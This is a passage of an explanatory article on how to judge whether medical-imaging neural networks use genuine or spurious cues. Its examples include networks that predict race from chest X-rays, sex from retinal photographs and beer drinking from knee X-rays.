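If a pattern comes from one clinic's equipment, it should stop being predictive at other clinics. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients at one clinic avoid beer, compared with 200 of 1,000 at another. A network that learned only to tell the clinics apart would predict beer avoidance with an AUC of about 0.71 on the pooled scans and 0.5 at either clinic alone. These numbers are invented, but Koback and colleagues found that patients differed considerably between the real clinics.

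The networks that predict race passed this test. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on one collection of chest X-rays and tested it on another, the AUC was still between 0.96 and 0.98. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also did well. A different team had reached an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays, and Gichoya and colleagues think the way that team trained its network may be the reason.

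The evidence on sex is more mixed. Poplin and colleagues tested their networks on new patients, but from the same two sources as the training data. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, found that their model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% at another site and was lower for patients with disease in the fovea, the center of the retina. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained networks on a varied group of hospital patients and got an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans. The cue clearly exists in more than one dataset, although the AUC of 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues got may be hard to reach with other patients.

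A network's success at other clinics can't rule out a misleading cue that is present at all of them. Some ophthalmologists suggested, only half seriously, that the network that predicts sex was detecting traces of mascara. A network that relied on mascara could do well in clinics around the world without having learned anything about the eye.

### Controlling for other explanations

Researchers can also check whether some known difference between patients explains the result. Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race without the images, using facts that an X-ray might reveal:

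| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 at most |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 at most |

The image networks did far better than any of these. They also reached 0.94 on patients whose X-rays showed no disease and did almost as well when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the images, which include bone.

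One result fits less well. When the team trained a network on data in which diseases were equally common in each racial group, its AUC was only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left fewer images for training, which could explain the drop, but removing the differences in disease rates may also have contributed. The article's abstract says that the networks don't rely on proxies for race, but its discussion says that a combination of these proxies and other features could be part of the explanation.

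According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, attempts to eliminate misleading cues in the knee X-rays, such as equipment and site markers, were only marginally successful because the networks learned other hidden patterns. A network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* quotes the researchers' caution that a network's ability to learn such a cue doesn't prove that it uses the cue for another task.

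Researchers can control only for differences they have thought of and recorded. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) compares men and women matched for age, ethnicity and disease severity, so those three can't explain a difference between the groups. An unrecorded factor, such as the camera, still might.

Flaws in the data may not fully explain the beer result. A knee X-ray probably gives some indication of a patient's sex, age and weight, all of which may be related to drinking beer. If so, part of the correlation could hold at other clinics even though beer leaves no mark on the knee. That part would be spurious on the causal view but legitimate on the generalization view.

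### Looking for a mechanism

We can be more confident in a pattern if we know what produces it. Many researchers start with a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, but a convincing heatmap is weak evidence of a discovery. Poplin and colleagues showed three ophthalmologists 100 heatmaps for each predicted variable. The heatmaps for sex highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. These heatmaps came from smaller networks than the ones that made the best predictions, and they show which parts of an image affected a prediction but not which features of those parts mattered. The knee study also produced heatmaps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls spurious.

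Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained a network on UK Biobank photographs to identify sex, and it was 82.9% accurate. They then covered small parts of 120 photographs with gray squares to see which parts affected the prediction. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs. The size and position of the disc did not separate men from women, but after looking at hundreds of photographs, the researchers noticed that the angles between certain blood vessels differed.

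An earlier study by Yamashita and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from anatomy. Women's eyeballs tend to be shaped more like a rugby ball, which brings the upper and lower vessels closer together. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) also reports that women's retinas reflect more green and blue and that their optic discs are more oval. In young adults, a combination of such measurements identified sex with an AUC of 0.78.

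This is good evidence that the retina differs between the sexes. But the gap between 0.78 and 0.97 is wide, even allowing for the different patients, so the known differences may account for only part of what the network uses. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind the network's predictions as elusive.

Gichoya and colleagues did not find the mechanism by which neural networks predict race from X-rays. They filtered X-rays until the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the images were X-rays, and the networks still predicted race well. The networks could usually predict race from one ninth of an image almost as accurately as from the whole. There may be no single mechanism, because the researchers define race as a social, political and legal category rather than a biological one. Many small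 differences in bodies, lives and medical care could each contribute.

People are good at inventing plausible mechanisms, so having one isn't enough. Beer raises the risk of gout, and gout can damage the knee, so a researcher who believed the beer result could easily have explained it. An explanation deserves more confidence if it makes a new prediction that could be wrong.

### Changing the image or the patient

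Dieck and colleagues made such a prediction to test another explanation of how the network classifies sex. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random. This might create a patchwork in the light-sensitive cells of the retina that men don't have. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork, so a network that relied on the patchwork should not classify their eyes as female. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs of their eyes as female, so the researchers rejected the explanation.

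Turner syndrome is useful here because it is a difference in the patient. More often, researchers change the image instead, as Dieck and colleagues did with the gray squares. *RoentMod* (2026) generates edited chest X-rays to test whether a diagnostic model uses a shortcut.

Such an edit shows how the model responds, but it doesn't give us information about the patient. The altered dog pictures also changed a network's answer, although the animals were still dogs. To find out whether a pattern depends on the patient, we have to vary the patient's condition, or keep it fixed and vary everything else. For the beer network, we could X-ray the same knees at two clinics on the same day. If the predictions changed, they would have to depend on something other than whether the patient drinks beer.

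Covering parts of an image can also miss a cue that is spread across the whole image. Removing any one ninth of a chest X-ray made little difference to the race networks. Covering the regions that the heatmaps highlighted reduced their performance, but the AUC was at least 0.67. The covered regions may still have been important, because the network could find similar information elsewhere. For the same reason, deleting a few regions is unlikely to stop a diagnostic model from detecting race.

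### Teaching people to see the cue

If people can learn to use a pattern, it is no longer invisible, and they can begin to investigate it without the network. Dieck and colleagues created an online quiz that explained the difference in vessel angles, gave participants 50 photographs to practice on and then tested them on another 50. The 210 participants averaged 54%, significantly better than chance but far below the network's 82.9%, and the ophthalmologists among them did no better than the rest.

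The best participants scored around 70%, but this may have been luck, because we would expect about the same top score if 210 people guessed on every photograph. The quiz therefore shows that people can learn a little from the vessel angles, but it isn't strong evidence that anyone became good at it. The researchers suspect the network also uses features that nobody has identified.

A cue isn't legitimate just because people can learn it. Anyone can see the metal token on a chest X-ray, and with a little practice, people might also learn to recognize the five clinics in the knee study and predict who avoids beer. Visibility makes a cue easier to investigate, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy.

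### A real pattern with nothing new in it

A network can detect something real about patients that is not new to medicine. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict from a retinal photograph whether a patient would have a heart attack or another major cardiac event within five years. Its AUC was 0.70. Age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking alone gave an AUC of 0.72, and adding the photograph gave 0.73. Only 105 patients in the test set had an event, so these differences are well within the margin of error. Since the retina also reveals age, sex and blood pressure to some extent, the network may mostly have recovered risk factors that doctors already use. It could still be useful when a patient's records are incomplete.

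The race cue is also real in this sense, since it predicts patients' self-reported race at several hospitals. Whether a model should use it to diagnose disease is a separate question. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) defines shortcuts in medical imaging as signals that are non-causal, irrelevant to the task and unstable when the data change, and it lists demographic information as an example. But the race cue that Gichoya and colleagues found was very stable. If it is a shortcut in a diagnostic model, that must be because race is irrelevant to the diagnosis or because using it harms patients, which is a different objection.

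Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether diagnostic models use race. They cite earlier studies in which such models missed disease more often in Black and female patients, and say that models appear to use their ability to recognize race. The caution from the knee study also applies here, because a network that can learn race when trained to predict it may not use race when trained to find pneumonia. To find out, researchers would have to change the racial cue in an X-ray without changing the signs of disease, but nobody yet knows exactly what that cue is.
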